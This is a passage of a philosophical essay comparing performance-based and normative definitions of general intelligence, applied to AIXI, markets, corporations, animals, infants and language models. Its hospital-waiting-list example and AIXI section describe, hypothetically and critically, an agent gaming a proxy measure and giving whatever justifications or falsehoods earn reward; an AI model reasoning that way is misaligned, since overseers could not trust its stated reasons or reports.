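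The definition makes intelligence social. If nobody else had ever assessed Ana's claims or taught her to assess them, it is hard to see how her being right would differ from her merely feeling sure. Once she has learned to argue with others, she can raise Ben's objection herself while alone in the hall. Negarestani similarly describes a mind as able to take up a collective perspective "virtually". So the definition requires standards that other people could apply, but other people don't always have to be present.

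This view of sapience also makes intelligence depend on language. In Brandom's game of giving and asking for reasons, both reasons and the claims they support are assertions, so a creature without anything like sentences cannot give reasons. Sellars went further and denied that anyone is aware of the logical space of facts and kinds before learning a language. Negarestani adds that language in this sense includes more than the languages people speak now, and he expects artificial languages that could surpass them in both grammar and meaning.

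Finally, a general intelligence can revise its own norms and ends. Negarestani asks why an artificial general intelligence would want to make coffee that tastes good to humans. He is criticizing a well-known kind of test for general intelligence, in which the evaluator sets the task and the system only has to complete it. For Negarestani, intelligence involves a loop in which an agent's understanding of itself gives it reasons to change, and the change gives it a new understanding of itself.

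Aims can enter the scorekeeping game in much the same way as claims. Suppose a hospital manager sets out to shorten the waiting list, and a nurse points out that the list is shrinking because patients are giving up on treatment. The manager could dispute the figures, or admit that the list was a poor stand-in for getting people treated and adopt a different aim. An agent rewarded for a short list would score well on Legg and Hutter's measure by carrying on, using the nurse's remark only as information about how to keep the list short.

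Negarestani (2014), in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II*, argues in effect that an agent that can change its own rules can still be bound by rules, because a commitment isn't an impulse that someone can have and then forget. A commitment has ramifications, and the obligations grow as people work them out. Someone committed to being a rational creature may thus be obliged to give up their present idea of what a human being is. Negarestani (2022), in *The Inhuman*, describes autonomy as constructing ourselves by "our own self-correcting rules". To do this, we have to identify and understand natural constraints, including those of biology and physics, and change them where we can.

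Negarestani sometimes seems to claim more than this argument supports. Introducing the conversation, Mackay attributes to the book the view that we have a responsibility to keep transforming ourselves, and even that intelligence ceases to exist if it stops expanding. But an agent could examine its ends, listen to every objection and reasonably keep those ends, while still being able to give reasons and respond to them. Brandom's materials support including the capacity to revise one's ends in the definition, but a duty to keep revising them needs a separate argument.

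A review in Triple Ampersand (2019) describes Negarestani's book as broadly rationalist about language and mind but departing from Sellars's account of reasoning. For the definition of general intelligence, the largest difference is emphasis. Sellars explained how a person can know that a thing is green, while Negarestani asks what minds could turn themselves into.

### Generality as openness to revision

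On this view, an intelligence is general if it can question and replace any claim or aim. The idea comes from Sellars, who considered science rational because it is a self-correcting enterprise that "can put any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once". When Ana checked the time of the last train, she relied on her eyesight and on the website with the current timetable. She could have doubted the website too, but only by trusting something else.

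This kind of generality depends little on the range of one's skills. A farmer who has never left the valley and knows nothing about chess or vaccines can still wonder whether the family was right to disinherit a cousin, and change sides after hearing the cousin's story. The winner can handle chess, vaccines and takeover bids but can't ask whether a takeover is worth attempting. A supporter of Legg and Hutter would say that the farmer has one skill the winner lacks, and lacks a million that the winner has. Negarestani would say that the farmer's ability applies to all the other skills, because the farmer could ask questions about any of them.

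Anyone who replaces a standard needs some way to tell whether the new one is better. Negarestani's example is gravitation. Einstein's theory replaced Newton's but had to recover Newton's results as a special case, so physicists can explain what the old theory got right. Negarestani contrasts this with drifting, in which a concept breaks into unrelated local versions. Physicists can compare the two theories because both make predictions about the same planets, but it is less clear how to compare an old aim with a new one. The hospital manager at least kept the underlying purpose of treating people, whereas a more radical change might leave no common basis for comparison.

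There is also a limit to what "any" can mean. People can and often do argue about what counts as good evidence. But someone who argues against giving reasons has to give some, and someone who abandons reasons without argument has stopped taking part in the practice rather than revised it. Negarestani, returning to his earlier essay in a piece for Triple Ampersand (2025), describes politeness towards a position that "immunizes itself against reasons" as a form of complicity.

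### Why the definition gives a status and no number

Brandom's "score" is a record of claims, not a points total for ranking players, and a player with a terrible score is as much a player as anyone else. Ranking speakers by the share of their claims to which they are entitled would be absurd as a measure of intelligence. Somebody who asserts only that 2 + 2 = 4 is entitled to everything they say, so they would rank above a scientist who might turn out to be entitled to sixty of a hundred daring hypotheses. A parrot couldn't be ranked at all, because it has no score.

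A numerical scale also needs a fixed standard. Legg and Hutter can compare two agents because the environments, rewards and weights stay the same for both. Under the normative definition, the ability to change the standard is part of intelligence, so no list of fixed tasks can measure all of it. People can still say that one participant reasons better than another about trains or hospitals, but they are judging by norms that both participants accept for the time being, and the result doesn't carry over to every other subject.

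The definition can be treated as a threshold, but the threshold is vague. Brandom says that understanding a claim requires understanding at least some of its consequences, but he doesn't say how many. A beginner who knows that red things are coloured but isn't sure whether something can be red and green all over is presumably near the threshold. Many useful statuses, such as adulthood, have vague boundaries, and people don't usually conclude that they are really quantities.

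It is also unclear whether individuals or communities have the status. Urbanomic's page for *Intelligence and Spirit* describes the book's subject as an "impersonal and collective evolution" of thought. No individual has ever questioned all of their beliefs, and most people defer to physicists about particle physics. If generality means that every claim is open to challenge, it may be truer of a community than of any member. An individual could then count as generally intelligent by being able to take part in such a community. That seems the best reading for comparing single systems, though it makes an individual's intelligence depend partly on which communities it could join.

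### Whether adult speech is the right model

Ana and Ben are articulate adults, as are nearly all the characters in this tradition's examples. A critic may suspect that these philosophers treat giving and answering for reasons as the essence of mind because they are good at it. Infants and animals do a great deal without this ability.

Negarestani raises a version of this worry. If people recognise intelligence only by analogy with their own reasoning, they may be projecting their own image onto the universe, and he complains that research on artificial general intelligence neglects this question. But he also accuses those who use present-day human abilities as the benchmark of parochialism, and calls conservative tests for artificial general intelligence "conformist counterparts of the parochial concepts of the human". His own definition refers to what minds do, so it doesn't require a human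 body, human tastes or any existing language.

This is a good answer to the accusation that the definition favours humans as a species, but it doesn't cover something that never asserts or challenges anything, however resourceful it is. Negarestani could say that such a thing has intelligent behaviour, the lowest level of his hierarchy, and that we don't have to use the same word for that and for sapience. The remaining disagreement would be about which of the two should be called intelligence.

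Technosphere Magazine's *The Inclosure of Reason* argues that cutting reason off from the senses, the environment and interaction neglects the part that representation plays in reasoning, and that intelligence realised in different ways may not be equivalent. If so, two systems could keep the same score in conversation while differing in something that matters to their intelligence. Brandom's theory accommodates this better than the swatch examples suggest. He thinks that moves from sentence to sentence may be enough to give content to some abstract mathematical concepts, but not to ordinary ones. For a concept like "red", the circumstances in which people apply it also count, which brings in the senses. But the objection is that perception and surroundings should shape reasoning itself, and the rules of the game don't reflect that.

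### Laurier's doubt about commitment

Everything so far assumes that commitment is a normative status, something with an "ought" in it. Brandom says that commitment and entitlement correspond to the familiar notions of obligation and permission. Laurier shows that they don't, because anyone obliged to do a thing is also permitted to do it, while a speaker can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it. Ana was in this position after Ben mentioned the expiry date. A commitment also doesn't always come with a reason. Someone who has announced that they will kill their neighbour is in a sense committed to it, but Laurier doubts that this gives them any reason to do it.

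Laurier's more serious point is about how one commitment leads to another. On Brandom's account, anyone committed to the sky's being red is thereby committed to its not being blue. Laurier points out that it would be impossible, rather than irrational, to have the first commitment without the second. People can normally violate a norm, but nobody could violate this link between commitments, so it doesn't look like a norm and might be described as automatic bookkeeping.

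Laurier repairs the account by looking at what speakers acknowledge. Someone could acknowledge that the sky is red and refuse to acknowledge that it isn't blue, but they would be irrational. This fits well with Brandom's own remark that players can fail to do what they are committed to, because a player who forgets to add "coloured" to the list has failed to acknowledge something. Laurier presents the argument as clarification and doesn't reject explaining inference in normative terms.

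But Laurier's repair makes Brandom's explanation circular. Brandom hoped to use commitment and entitlement to explain intentional acts, which are about something and can be done for a reason. The repair relies on acknowledgment, which is itself an intentional act. This is less of a problem for a definition of general intelligence, which can assume that some systems perform intentional acts and specify which of them are generally intelligent. The definition would still need a way to distinguish a machine that acknowledges a mistake from one that just prints "I was wrong". The theory of commitment was supposed to provide that distinction, but after Laurier's repair it can't do so by itself.

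### Measurement and membership

An engineer who wants to track progress can test for sapience even though this definition doesn't provide a number. As Legg and Hutter argue, a definition isn't meant to be a test. An evaluator could check whether a system draws the consequences of what it has said, notices when two of its claims are incompatible, and withdraws a claim when its support fails but not when someone merely repeats an objection more forcefully.

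The reply only partly succeeds. Legg and Veness could approximate Υ without any judge having to agree with the agents about anything. But an evaluator who scores a withdrawal has to judge the objection, and other evaluators may reasonably disagree. No pass mark would turn skill at handling reasons into the status, either. Sellars would probably have accepted this, since he denied that calling something knowledge is an empirical description. But it remains a disadvantage for someone who wants to compare this year's system with last year's.

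The same difficulty arises over who decides that a system is a participant. Brandom treats commitment and entitlement as statuses that speakers' attitudes create. This suggests that a community could make anything a participant by treating it as one. If the guests at the party kept score for the parrot in earnest, asked for its reasons and recorded its silence as a refusal to answer, the parrot would have commitments. A community could also deny people this status by refusing to listen to them, as slave-owning societies did when their courts refused to hear slaves' testimony.

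Neither result is acceptable, and Brandom's text contains the start of an answer. He says that we refuse to count the parrot as asserting anything because it is unaware of what would follow from the claim. That reason is a fact about the parrot, so the guests who keep score for it are mistaken. We can also extend his argument about the swatch to the excluded people. "She can give reasons for what she says" and "The court treats her as able to give reasons" are incompatible with different claims. "The court ignores everyone from her village" counts against the second but not the first. A community can therefore be wrong about who belongs in the space of reasons, even though the space exists only because communities keep score.

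That protects the definition from the charge that the majority simply decides who is a member, but it doesn't provide a procedure for deciding hard cases. The people who judge whether a newcomer can give reasons have to use their own sense of what counts as a reason. If the newcomer's standards differ from theirs, they may dismiss a good but strange argument as noise, or mistake fluent nonsense for reasoning. They can correct such mistakes only by continuing the conversation, which requires treating the newcomer as a participant before they know whether it is one.

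## Systems on which the definitions disagree

AIXI would be unusual in a conversation because its formula specifies exactly how it chooses what to say. It treats an objection as one more observation that may help it predict reward, and it does not evaluate whether the reward is worth having.

### AIXI and justifications that earn reward

AIXI has the highest possible Υ, but it fits Yudkowsky's definition badly. AIXI has a clear preference ordering, since it ranks outcomes by total reward, and its optimization power would be enormous. But the definition also requires efficiency, and AIXI needs unlimited computation. Any finite number of bits of optimization power divided by an infinite number of operations is zero. Comparing AIXI only with systems that use the same resources doesn't help, because no real system has unlimited computation.

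The normative definition is harder to apply. Suppose an examiner questions AIXI and rewards each good answer. On a reasonable reference machine and with enough practice, AIXI would learn to answer as Ana did about the last train. It would cite the timetable, admit that the timetable had expired and take the claim back. To predict which answers the examiner will accept on new subjects, it would have to keep track of which claims follow from which. Unlike Brandom's parrot, it would know that red things are coloured, at least in the sense that it would never ignore this when doing so would reduce its reward. Someone who read only the transcript would have no grounds for denying that AIXI meets the definition.

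The examiner could find out more by changing the rewards. If she rewarded AIXI for insisting on 11:40 whatever the timetable showed, it would do so once it had detected the change. A bribed witness would do the same, yet Brandom's account still counts such a witness as a participant in the game of giving and asking for reasons. Pointing out the contradiction gives the witness a reason to return to the truth, even if greed outweighs it, but it affects AIXI only if it is evidence that the reward will change. A sceptic may doubt that the witness is any different, and conduct alone might never settle that. We can be sure about AIXI only because we have its formula, and no one has such a formula for a language model.

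So AIXI would pass any examination if it expected passing to earn reward, and a philosopher who wants to exclude it needs other grounds. One is that AIXI is accountable to no one, since any people in its hypotheses matter to its calculation only through their effect on reward. A stronger ground is Negarestani's requirement that a general intelligence be able to revise its own ends. AIXI could argue eloquently that its reward was worthless if it expected the argument to earn reward, but it would still pursue that reward. Someone who accepted Brandom's theory of assertion but not this requirement would find AIXI much harder to exclude.

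### Natural selection

Natural selection retains chance mutations that help their carriers reproduce, and over billions of years these have produced animals such as rabbits. Very few arrangements of a rabbit's atoms would make a living animal, so the process has vast optimization power. *Optimization* nevertheless calls evolution "stupid by human standards", solely because it is inefficient. Engineers couldn't build a butterfly in 2008, but they used far less time and material than an ecosystem of millions of species. Yudkowsky doesn't object to evolution's breadth. In a reply to a commenter, he grouped natural selection with human general intelligence as able to optimize across domains, unlike the AI of the time and animals other than primates.

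That verdict depends on the comparison with engineers. Suppose each of an organism's 100 genes is either good or bad, and 50 are bad. Finding a genome with 100 good genes by trying whole genomes at random would take about 10³⁰ attempts. A process that switches one random gene at a time, and keeps the change if it helps, needs about 450 attempts on average. An engineer who knew which genes were bad would need only 50 switches. Real selection is much slower, because each attempt takes an animal's lifetime and many helpful mutations die out by accident, but it still does far better than chance.

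Υ needs an agent that receives observations and rewards, and it is not obvious what these would be in natural selection. Offspring might serve as the reward. Legg and Hutter consider this standard when they discuss how to validate intelligence tests for animals, and remark that bacteria might then be the most intelligent life on Earth. A deeper problem is that when a mutation spreads, the extra offspring are themselves the change in the population, so natural selection doesn't receive a reward and then respond to it. It is also unclear whether the agent would be a gene, a species or all life together.

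A programmer can remove these difficulties by writing an evolutionary algorithm, which breeds candidate solutions and copies the ones that earn the most reward. The program can act in any of Legg and Hutter's environments, so it has a Υ score. That score would depend on how quickly the program learns, even though Υ does not take efficiency into account. In the alternation game, the available reward halves every cycle, so if the program spends its first 20 cycles testing one generation, what it learns from them can earn it at most about a millionth of a point. But the programmer chose the candidates and rewards, which nobody did for the evolution of rabbits.

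The normative definition excludes natural selection because selection makes no claims that could be defended or withdrawn. A biologist who explains why desert hares have large ears, by contrast, has to answer a colleague's objections. When a species dies out unexpectedly, selection hasn't made a mistake, just as a planet hasn't made one when it leaves its predicted path.

### Markets

Unlike natural selection, a market consists of people who can reason. Suppose ten fans bid for three concert tickets, which can be allocated in 120 ways. If the tickets go to the three fans willing to pay the most, the market has produced the best allocation as ranked by willingness to pay. This result scores about 6.9 bits if all the allocations were otherwise equally likely. The ranking also passes Yudkowsky's test of usefulness, because an observer can use it to predict who will get the tickets without following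 the bidding. But the observer could also rank the allocations by how much the ticket holders love the band. If the tickets went to the richest fans and they are the least keen, the same result scores almost nothing.

Efficiency is harder to judge because the bidders do much of the work in their heads. Yudkowsky is willing to treat a whole economy as part of an optimization process, and points out that no single crew could build a nuclear power plant without an economy and a history of science to draw on.

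Some researchers have extended universal intelligence tests to groups. In *Factors of Collective Intelligence*, Chmait, Dowe and colleagues (2016) give efficient markets as an example of collective intelligence. They placed simulated agents on a grid with two moving objects called Good and Evil. An agent earned a point for sharing a cell with Good and half a point for being next to it, and lost the same amounts for Evil. Agents could see only the neighbouring cells. In one version, ten agents held an auction every round. Each bid the highest reward it could see, and the winner chose a cell for everyone to head towards.

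On the smallest grid, agents that used the auction averaged 0.374 points per round, compared with 0.337 for the same kind of agent working alone. On the largest grid, where Good was harder to find, they averaged 0.144, compared with 0.042 alone. Agents that pooled everything they saw did even better on the largest grid, averaging 0.211. So an auction can help a group find reward, but it isn't always the best way to share information.

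But these figures are averages of the members' scores. Chmait and colleagues define the measure for any set of agents, whether or not they interact, so ten strangers who never meet also have a collective score. This score can show that an auction is good for the bidders, but not that the auction is an agent. A market has no reward of its own, only its traders' gains and losses, and some traders may lose heavily even when the average is high.

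Halmes (2013), in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, studied whether a group could be more or less intelligent than its cleverest member. The simulated groups voted on an answer, which gave each group a single output to score. Voting can produce either result. If five members answer a yes-or-no question and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 68% of the time when each member is right 60% of the time, but only about 32% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. A market price also combines many opinions into one number, which someone could score as a forecast. That person would be choosing the market's task, as the programmer did for the evolutionary algorithm.

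Under the normative definition, a market does not qualify as generally intelligent, even though every trader in it may. When the price of wheat jumps, commentators offer reasons but the market gives none, and when the price falls the next day, no claim has been withdrawn. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) draws on law to distinguish participants in a rule-governed order from mere instruments within it. By that standard, traders are participants because they sign contracts and can break them, but the market is not a party to those contracts. The company that runs a stock exchange can sign contracts and answer complaints, but it is a corporation and has to meet the definition as one.

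### Corporations

Υ applies to a corporation more easily than to a market. A corporation takes in information and acts through its contracts and products, and its profit is an obvious candidate for reward. List (2021) suggests in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that a profit-maximizing firm may fit economists' model of a self-interested rational agent better than any human being does.

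A corporation's score is harder to estimate, because profit measures success in one environment and Υ covers all computable ones. Some evidence suggests that groups have a general ability. *Superminds Test* (2026), a study of societies of AI agents, cites research by Woolley and colleagues in which a single factor predicted how well human groups did on diverse tasks. The factor depended more on social sensitivity and on how members interacted than on their individual ability, so a firm of clever people may still have low general ability as a group.

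Profit also reflects money, brands and legal rights, so Hanson's objection about wealth applies here too. Patel (2026) similarly points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, Stalin would be the most intelligent person in history. Patel argues that such politicians owe their power mainly to the authority and trust that lead others to cooperate with them. Applying Yudkowsky's remedy of dividing by resources would require deciding whether the loyalty of a firm's 50,000 employees is a resource the firm uses or part of the firm itself.

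The normative definition may apply to corporations. List defines an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. Firms can meet these conditions, but a random collection of pedestrians can't. List argues that we should take this literally because social scientists can't make sense of what some organizations do without treating them as agents, and we should provisionally believe in whatever our best explanations require. Disagreement among an organization's members doesn't count against its being an agent. But not every joint effort creates a new agent. When workers strike together, the agents are still the individual workers.

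Intentional agency isn't enough for sapience, since a firm could pursue goals without giving reasons for them. Boards and press offices do give reasons, but a critic can say that the reasons belong to the people who speak. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit reply in their book *Group Agency* (2011), which discusses what they call the discursive dilemma. Suppose three directors must decide whether to withdraw a drug. They agree to withdraw it only if it has a serious side effect that a warning label wouldn't prevent.

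| Director | Is the side effect serious? | Would a warning fail? | Withdraw the drug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osei | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brandt | Yes | No | No |
| Lin | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority opinions contradict one another. If the company announced all three, any journalist could ask why it was still selling a drug with a serious side effect that no warning would prevent. To reach a defensible position, the board needs something more than a majority vote on every question. It could vote on the two reasons and accept what follows, an approach that List and Pettit tend to favour. The company would then withdraw the drug, although two of its three directors think it should stay on sale. Its reasons and decision would be consistent, but only Osei holds the same combination of views.

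It is unclear how a board could adopt such a rule, since deciding as a group seems to require a group agent already. Part of the answer may be that customers and regulators hold a company to what it said last year, whichever director said it, which pushes the board to reason as one body.

Courts do the same. According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), a company can be responsible for wrongdoing even when nobody can identify the employee who did it, and it remains the same company even if every part of it changes. Investors can sue a company over a false statement in its prospectus. Liability alone doesn't make something a reasoner, though, since admiralty courts have long allowed claims against ships. Unlike a ship, a company can dispute the charge, or admit it and correct the statement.

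Companies can revise their ends as well. Suppose a pharmacy chain stops selling cigarettes because its directors decide that selling them conflicts with its purpose of improving health. If profit is its reward and sales fall, the decision lowers its measured success, but under Negarestani's definition it is evidence of intelligence. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) reports an argument by Hess that corporate agents act from their own "actional springs", and concludes that suitably organized groups can in principle have free will.

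Not all philosophers accept group agents. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) separates collective legal agency, as in the standard example of the corporation, from collective moral agency, which is more controversial. Some philosophers allow collectives only "aggregated" agency, the combined agency of their members. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's experimental work on how people come to coordinate their intentions. If there are only coordinated individuals, the normative definition applies to the directors and not to the company. The drug example makes that hard to maintain for a board that reasons by a fixed procedure, but it does not support applying the definition to a company whose founder decides everything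 and has the press office supply reasons afterwards.

### Animals and infants

Legg and Hutter mention a cat that has learned to hide whenever someone says "vet". Υ is easy to apply to the cat, since food can serve as a reward and hiding is an action, but the cat's score is hard to measure. Rats, for instance, learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses, so a test that uses lights may underrate them. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) recommends giving every subject the same task through an interface that suits it, and extends this idea to plants and communities. It concludes that an early prototype of a test for all kinds of subject did not measure intelligence properly, but it does not reject the idea of such a test.

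Υ scores an agent's response to every possible history, so an infant's score oddly includes what it would do after twenty years of experience. The infant and the later adult are one agent at two points in a history. The infant's future abilities raise its score in environments that last long enough and give rewards late, but it misses rewards that come early. Yudkowsky's score for a single result doesn't count future abilities, so a newborn exerts very little optimization power. Adult animals exert much more, but most do so in only a few domains.

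Animals and infants are the hardest cases for the normative definition, because they can do so much without asserting anything. One option is to exclude them and describe their abilities in other terms. List counts animals among the things that can be intentional agents, and notes that behavioural ecologists use game theory to explain animal behaviour. Adult humans can also reason about norms. On this account, a cat may have beliefs and goals and act sensibly on them, but it can't give reasons for what it does.

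A follower of Sellars could also look in animals for parts of the practice of giving and asking for reasons. Legg and Hutter mention deception and imitation in birds and apes, and an animal that deceives another may have some grasp of what the other expects. Kanzi, a bonobo who shares his name with Negarestani's automaton, learned to communicate with a keyboard of symbols, which he used mostly to make requests. A keeper can refuse a request for grapes, but the request contains no claim for Kanzi to back up. He would have been much closer to the practice if he had used the keyboard to dispute where the grapes were, and changed his mind when the keeper showed him.

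Infants also have the advantage of being taught. When a toddler says "hot", parents answer "No, that one's cold", holding the child to a standard the child doesn't yet understand. Bakshi cites research showing that children begin to recognise other people's false beliefs between the ages of three and four. Ben needed this ability to keep a score for Ana that differed from her own. A child could therefore gain the status in stages, while learning to make correct reports, accept corrections and eventually challenge other people.

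This answer doesn't cover a child who dies at two, before completing the apprenticeship. Someone who wants to include that child has to appeal to the kind of creature the child was, or to how the family treated it, and neither is an ability to give reasons. It seems better to say that a two-year-old has part of the ability and a newborn has none, and to decide how people should treat them on other grounds. Sapience can still differ in kind from what the cat has, even if children acquire it gradually, just as speaking French is different from not speaking it even though people learn it gradually.

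### The verdicts compared

| System | Universal intelligence (Υ) | Efficient optimization | Normative definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Highest possible | Enormous power, but needs unlimited computation | Excluded, because it can't revise its reward |
| Natural selection | No score unless someone supplies inputs and rewards | Powerful and broad, but slow and wasteful | Excluded, because it makes no claims |
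| Market | Scores the traders, not the market | Powerful on some orderings, with unclear costs | Excluded, though its traders qualify |
| Corporation | Has a score if profit or something else serves as reward | Powerful, but hard to separate from its resources | May qualify if it reasons as one body |
| Animal | Has a score that is hard to measure | Usually narrow | Excluded, or credited with part of the ability |
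| Infant | Gets credit for what it would later learn | Weak at first | Gains the ability in stages |

Both performance measures depend on a system's success, and Yudkowsky's also depends on the resources it uses, but neither depends on whether the system can explain that success. The normative definition is based on a system's standing as something that can answer for what it says and does, regardless of how much it achieves. A bankrupt company would score poorly on profit but would keep its standing as long as it could account for its losses.

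## Language models under each definition

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, then usually adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. It can produce reasons that nobody wrote for the occasion, whereas a company gives its reasons through the people who speak for it. For example, if a user asks how the model knows that the last train leaves at 11:40, it may cite a timetable. If the user replies that the timetable has expired, it may withdraw the claim.

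Language models are difficult for both normative and performance definitions of intelligence. Followers of Sellars can easily exclude natural selection and markets, which achieve a great deal without arguing. Anyone who excludes language models has to explain what they lack, because they achieve a great deal by producing arguments. Performance definitions have to score a system that does some things far better than people but fails at others that most people find easy.

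### High scores and easy mistakes

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, note that language models can score above the human average on IQ tests but struggle with some tasks as basic as counting.

The philosopher Susan Schneider calls chatbots based on language models "savant" systems because they far surpass people in some ways and fall short in others. She warns that anyone who expects AI to resemble a typical person before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard.

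Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this kind of profile "strange intelligence", meaning intelligence that is superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. Even within one domain, it may combine great insight with mistakes that few people would make. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but they deny that anyone can reduce this capacity to a single number without making arbitrary choices. An evaluator could sort tasks into types, weight them and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible set of weights would give a very different result. This is the same problem as the choice of reference machine, although the weights here don't depend on program length.

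Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against reading too much into one mistake. Researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it so slightly that people see no difference. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues suggest that classifiers respond consistently to image features people can't see, so these errors may not prove, as critics claim, that the classifier never understood the category. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions. On this view, neither a bizarre mistake nor a high IQ score is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

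That seems right for a performance definition. Under the normative definition, what happens after the mistake matters more. Someone who says one line in an illusion is longer than the other can measure both and take the claim back.

### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

If intelligence can't be reduced to one number, evaluators might stop trying to measure it. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, recommend measuring generality directly:

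E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

Here f_M(t) is model M's success on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of drawing each task. The formula resembles Υ, with Q in place of the simplicity weights. Dhar and colleagues want evaluators to drop two further assumptions, that some fixed set of tasks will always represent ability and that a single inner capacity called intelligence explains success. They show that models' results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that many treat as an intelligence test, poorly predict which models people prefer in LMArena.

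An average doesn't show where a model fails. One model may fail only at the hardest tasks and another only at trivial ones. Dhar and colleagues therefore plot the success rate ψ(h) against difficulty *h* and measure how widely the successes are spread around their average difficulty, h̄:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh,  Γ = 1/S

A high Γ is supposed to indicate generality. The table applies the formula to three invented systems, with tasks spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 8.

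| System | What it solves | Average success | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Every task up to difficulty 4 and none above | 50% | 0.43 |
| Erratic | Half the tasks at every difficulty | 50% | 0.22 |
| Complete | Every task | 100% | 0.15 |

The steady and erratic systems have the same average, but the steady one, whose failures are easier to predict, has a higher Γ, as Dhar and colleagues want. But the complete system has the lowest Γ, even though it solves everything the other two solve. Succeeding at harder tasks lowers a system's Γ, so Γ is useful only for comparing systems with similar overall success.

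Difficulty is also a problem, because Dhar and colleagues tie it to the resources a task requires, and those differ from one kind of solver to another. A language model with a strange profile would look like the erratic system if tasks were ranked by how hard people find them, but it might look much steadier if they were ranked by how hard language models find them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect this, since a system that works in an unfamiliar way should fail where people don't expect it to.

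Dhar and colleagues show that averaging over *n* independent tasks cuts the estimation error by a factor of about √n, so a hundred tasks give an estimate roughly ten times as precise as one. But this is an estimate of average success under Q, and someone has to decide which tasks matter by choosing Q. Their proposal therefore keeps the performance definition, though it drops the word "intelligence".

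### Scores for reward and efficiency

Language models fit Legg and Hutter's definition of an agent almost exactly, since they assign a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far. An evaluator could describe observations and rewards in text and treat the model's replies as actions.

The resulting Υ would depend heavily on very simple environments like the alternation game, where the model would have to work out the rule from a few rewards. Skill at advanced mathematics would count for almost nothing, because an environment that rewards proving a difficult theorem has to contain a proof checker and a statement of the theorem, so its program is far longer than that of the alternation game. Current models may well have a high Υ, but the work that impresses people most would not be the reason. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so it would lose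 track of early events in a long environment unless it kept notes.

Under Yudkowsky's definition, language models clearly optimize across domains, which Deep Blue didn't, but their efficiency depends on how one counts the computation used in training. Suppose training takes 10²⁶ operations and each answer takes 10¹⁵. If the model gives a billion answers, training adds 10¹⁷ operations to each, a hundred times as many as it takes to produce the answer. If it gives a trillion answers, training adds 10¹⁴ operations to each, only a tenth as many. The same model giving the same answers would therefore become more efficient by gaining users. One could leave training out, but then a person's schooling should probably be left out too.

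### The argument that models have no commitments

Neither performance score depends on whether a model means what its output says. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, describes the original article as arguing that models do not mean what they say. The argument relies on Brandom's view that understanding a claim requires following norms of inference, not merely behaving in a way that fits them. In training, a language model learns statistical regularities in how words occur together. Its output may therefore match a competent speaker's without the model following any norm, and the article calls such outputs "simulations of assertion".

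Sambrotta agrees, and suggests that language models produce "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but bind nobody. Sambrotta rejects two alternatives. The first is that a model asserts things on behalf of someone else, as a press officer does for a company. But if a chatbot tells a passenger that the last train leaves at 11:40, it is hard to say whose claim this is, since the developer may never have heard of the train. The second is that a model is like a young child, with a partial grasp of assertion. Sambrotta argues that a child has begun to respond to norms of inference, while a model responds only to statistical norms about words.

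The argument is weakest where it infers what a model can now do from how it learned. A neuroscientist could describe a child's learning as changes in the strength of connections between cells, without mentioning norms, and the child would still have learned to follow them. Sambrotta replies that when parents correct a child, they treat the child as answerable for what it said. But parents do this before the child can answer for anything, and many users treat chatbots the same way. If this treatment is enough to make a child answerable, chatbots have some claim to be answerable too. Otherwise, Sambrotta has to identify what the child has that the model lacks.

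Sambrotta (2023) had already suggested an answer in *If God Looked Into AIs*. Holding someone responsible involves praise, blame and sanctions, and a machine that can't suffer or enjoy anything can't experience these as reward or punishment. If current models feel nothing, this identifies a real difference, but it makes sentience a condition of sapience. Sambrotta's commentary notes that this is disputed, citing Simonelli's recent paper on "sapience without sentience", and says that models lack both sentience and the capacity for normative statuses, which leaves open what that capacity is.

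*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that taking part in a normative practice requires experience, intentionality and accountability. On this view, a model that outputs "Paris is the capital of France" hasn't made a commitment it is prepared to defend, and it inherits its apparent competence from the people who wrote its training text. But people also inherit most of their concepts, so inheritance alone can't disqualify the model.

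*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) makes a more specific proposal, building on Michael Dummett's comparison of truth with winning at chess. Someone who can sort final positions into wins and losses but doesn't know that players try to win doesn't understand what winning is. Similarly, someone who can label sentences true or false doesn't understand truth unless they see that speakers should assert only true ones. A speaker who sees this is normally motivated to avoid asserting what they judge to be false. An evaluator can partly test for this motivation by asking a model whether a sentence is true and then checking whether it will assert the same sentence elsewhere. A consistent model might still be acting from some other motive, as a chess player might want to win only for the prize money.

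### The case that Brandom's theory suits language models

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, use Brandom's theory to support a more favourable view. They ask which theory of meaning best explains how language models work. One standard theory says a sentence's meaning is the conditions under which it would be true. Arai and Tsugawa think this theory would make language models' output meaningless, because what counts as true for a model depends on its training data. A theory based on speakers' intentions would require deciding whether models have minds. Brandom's theory starts from the inferential relations between sentences, so they believe it can apply to language models without settling that question.

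Brandom's relations are normative, so Arai and Tsugawa also need a source of norms. They find one in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several answers to the same question, and a separate reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. For each pair, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −ln σ(r_better − r_worse)

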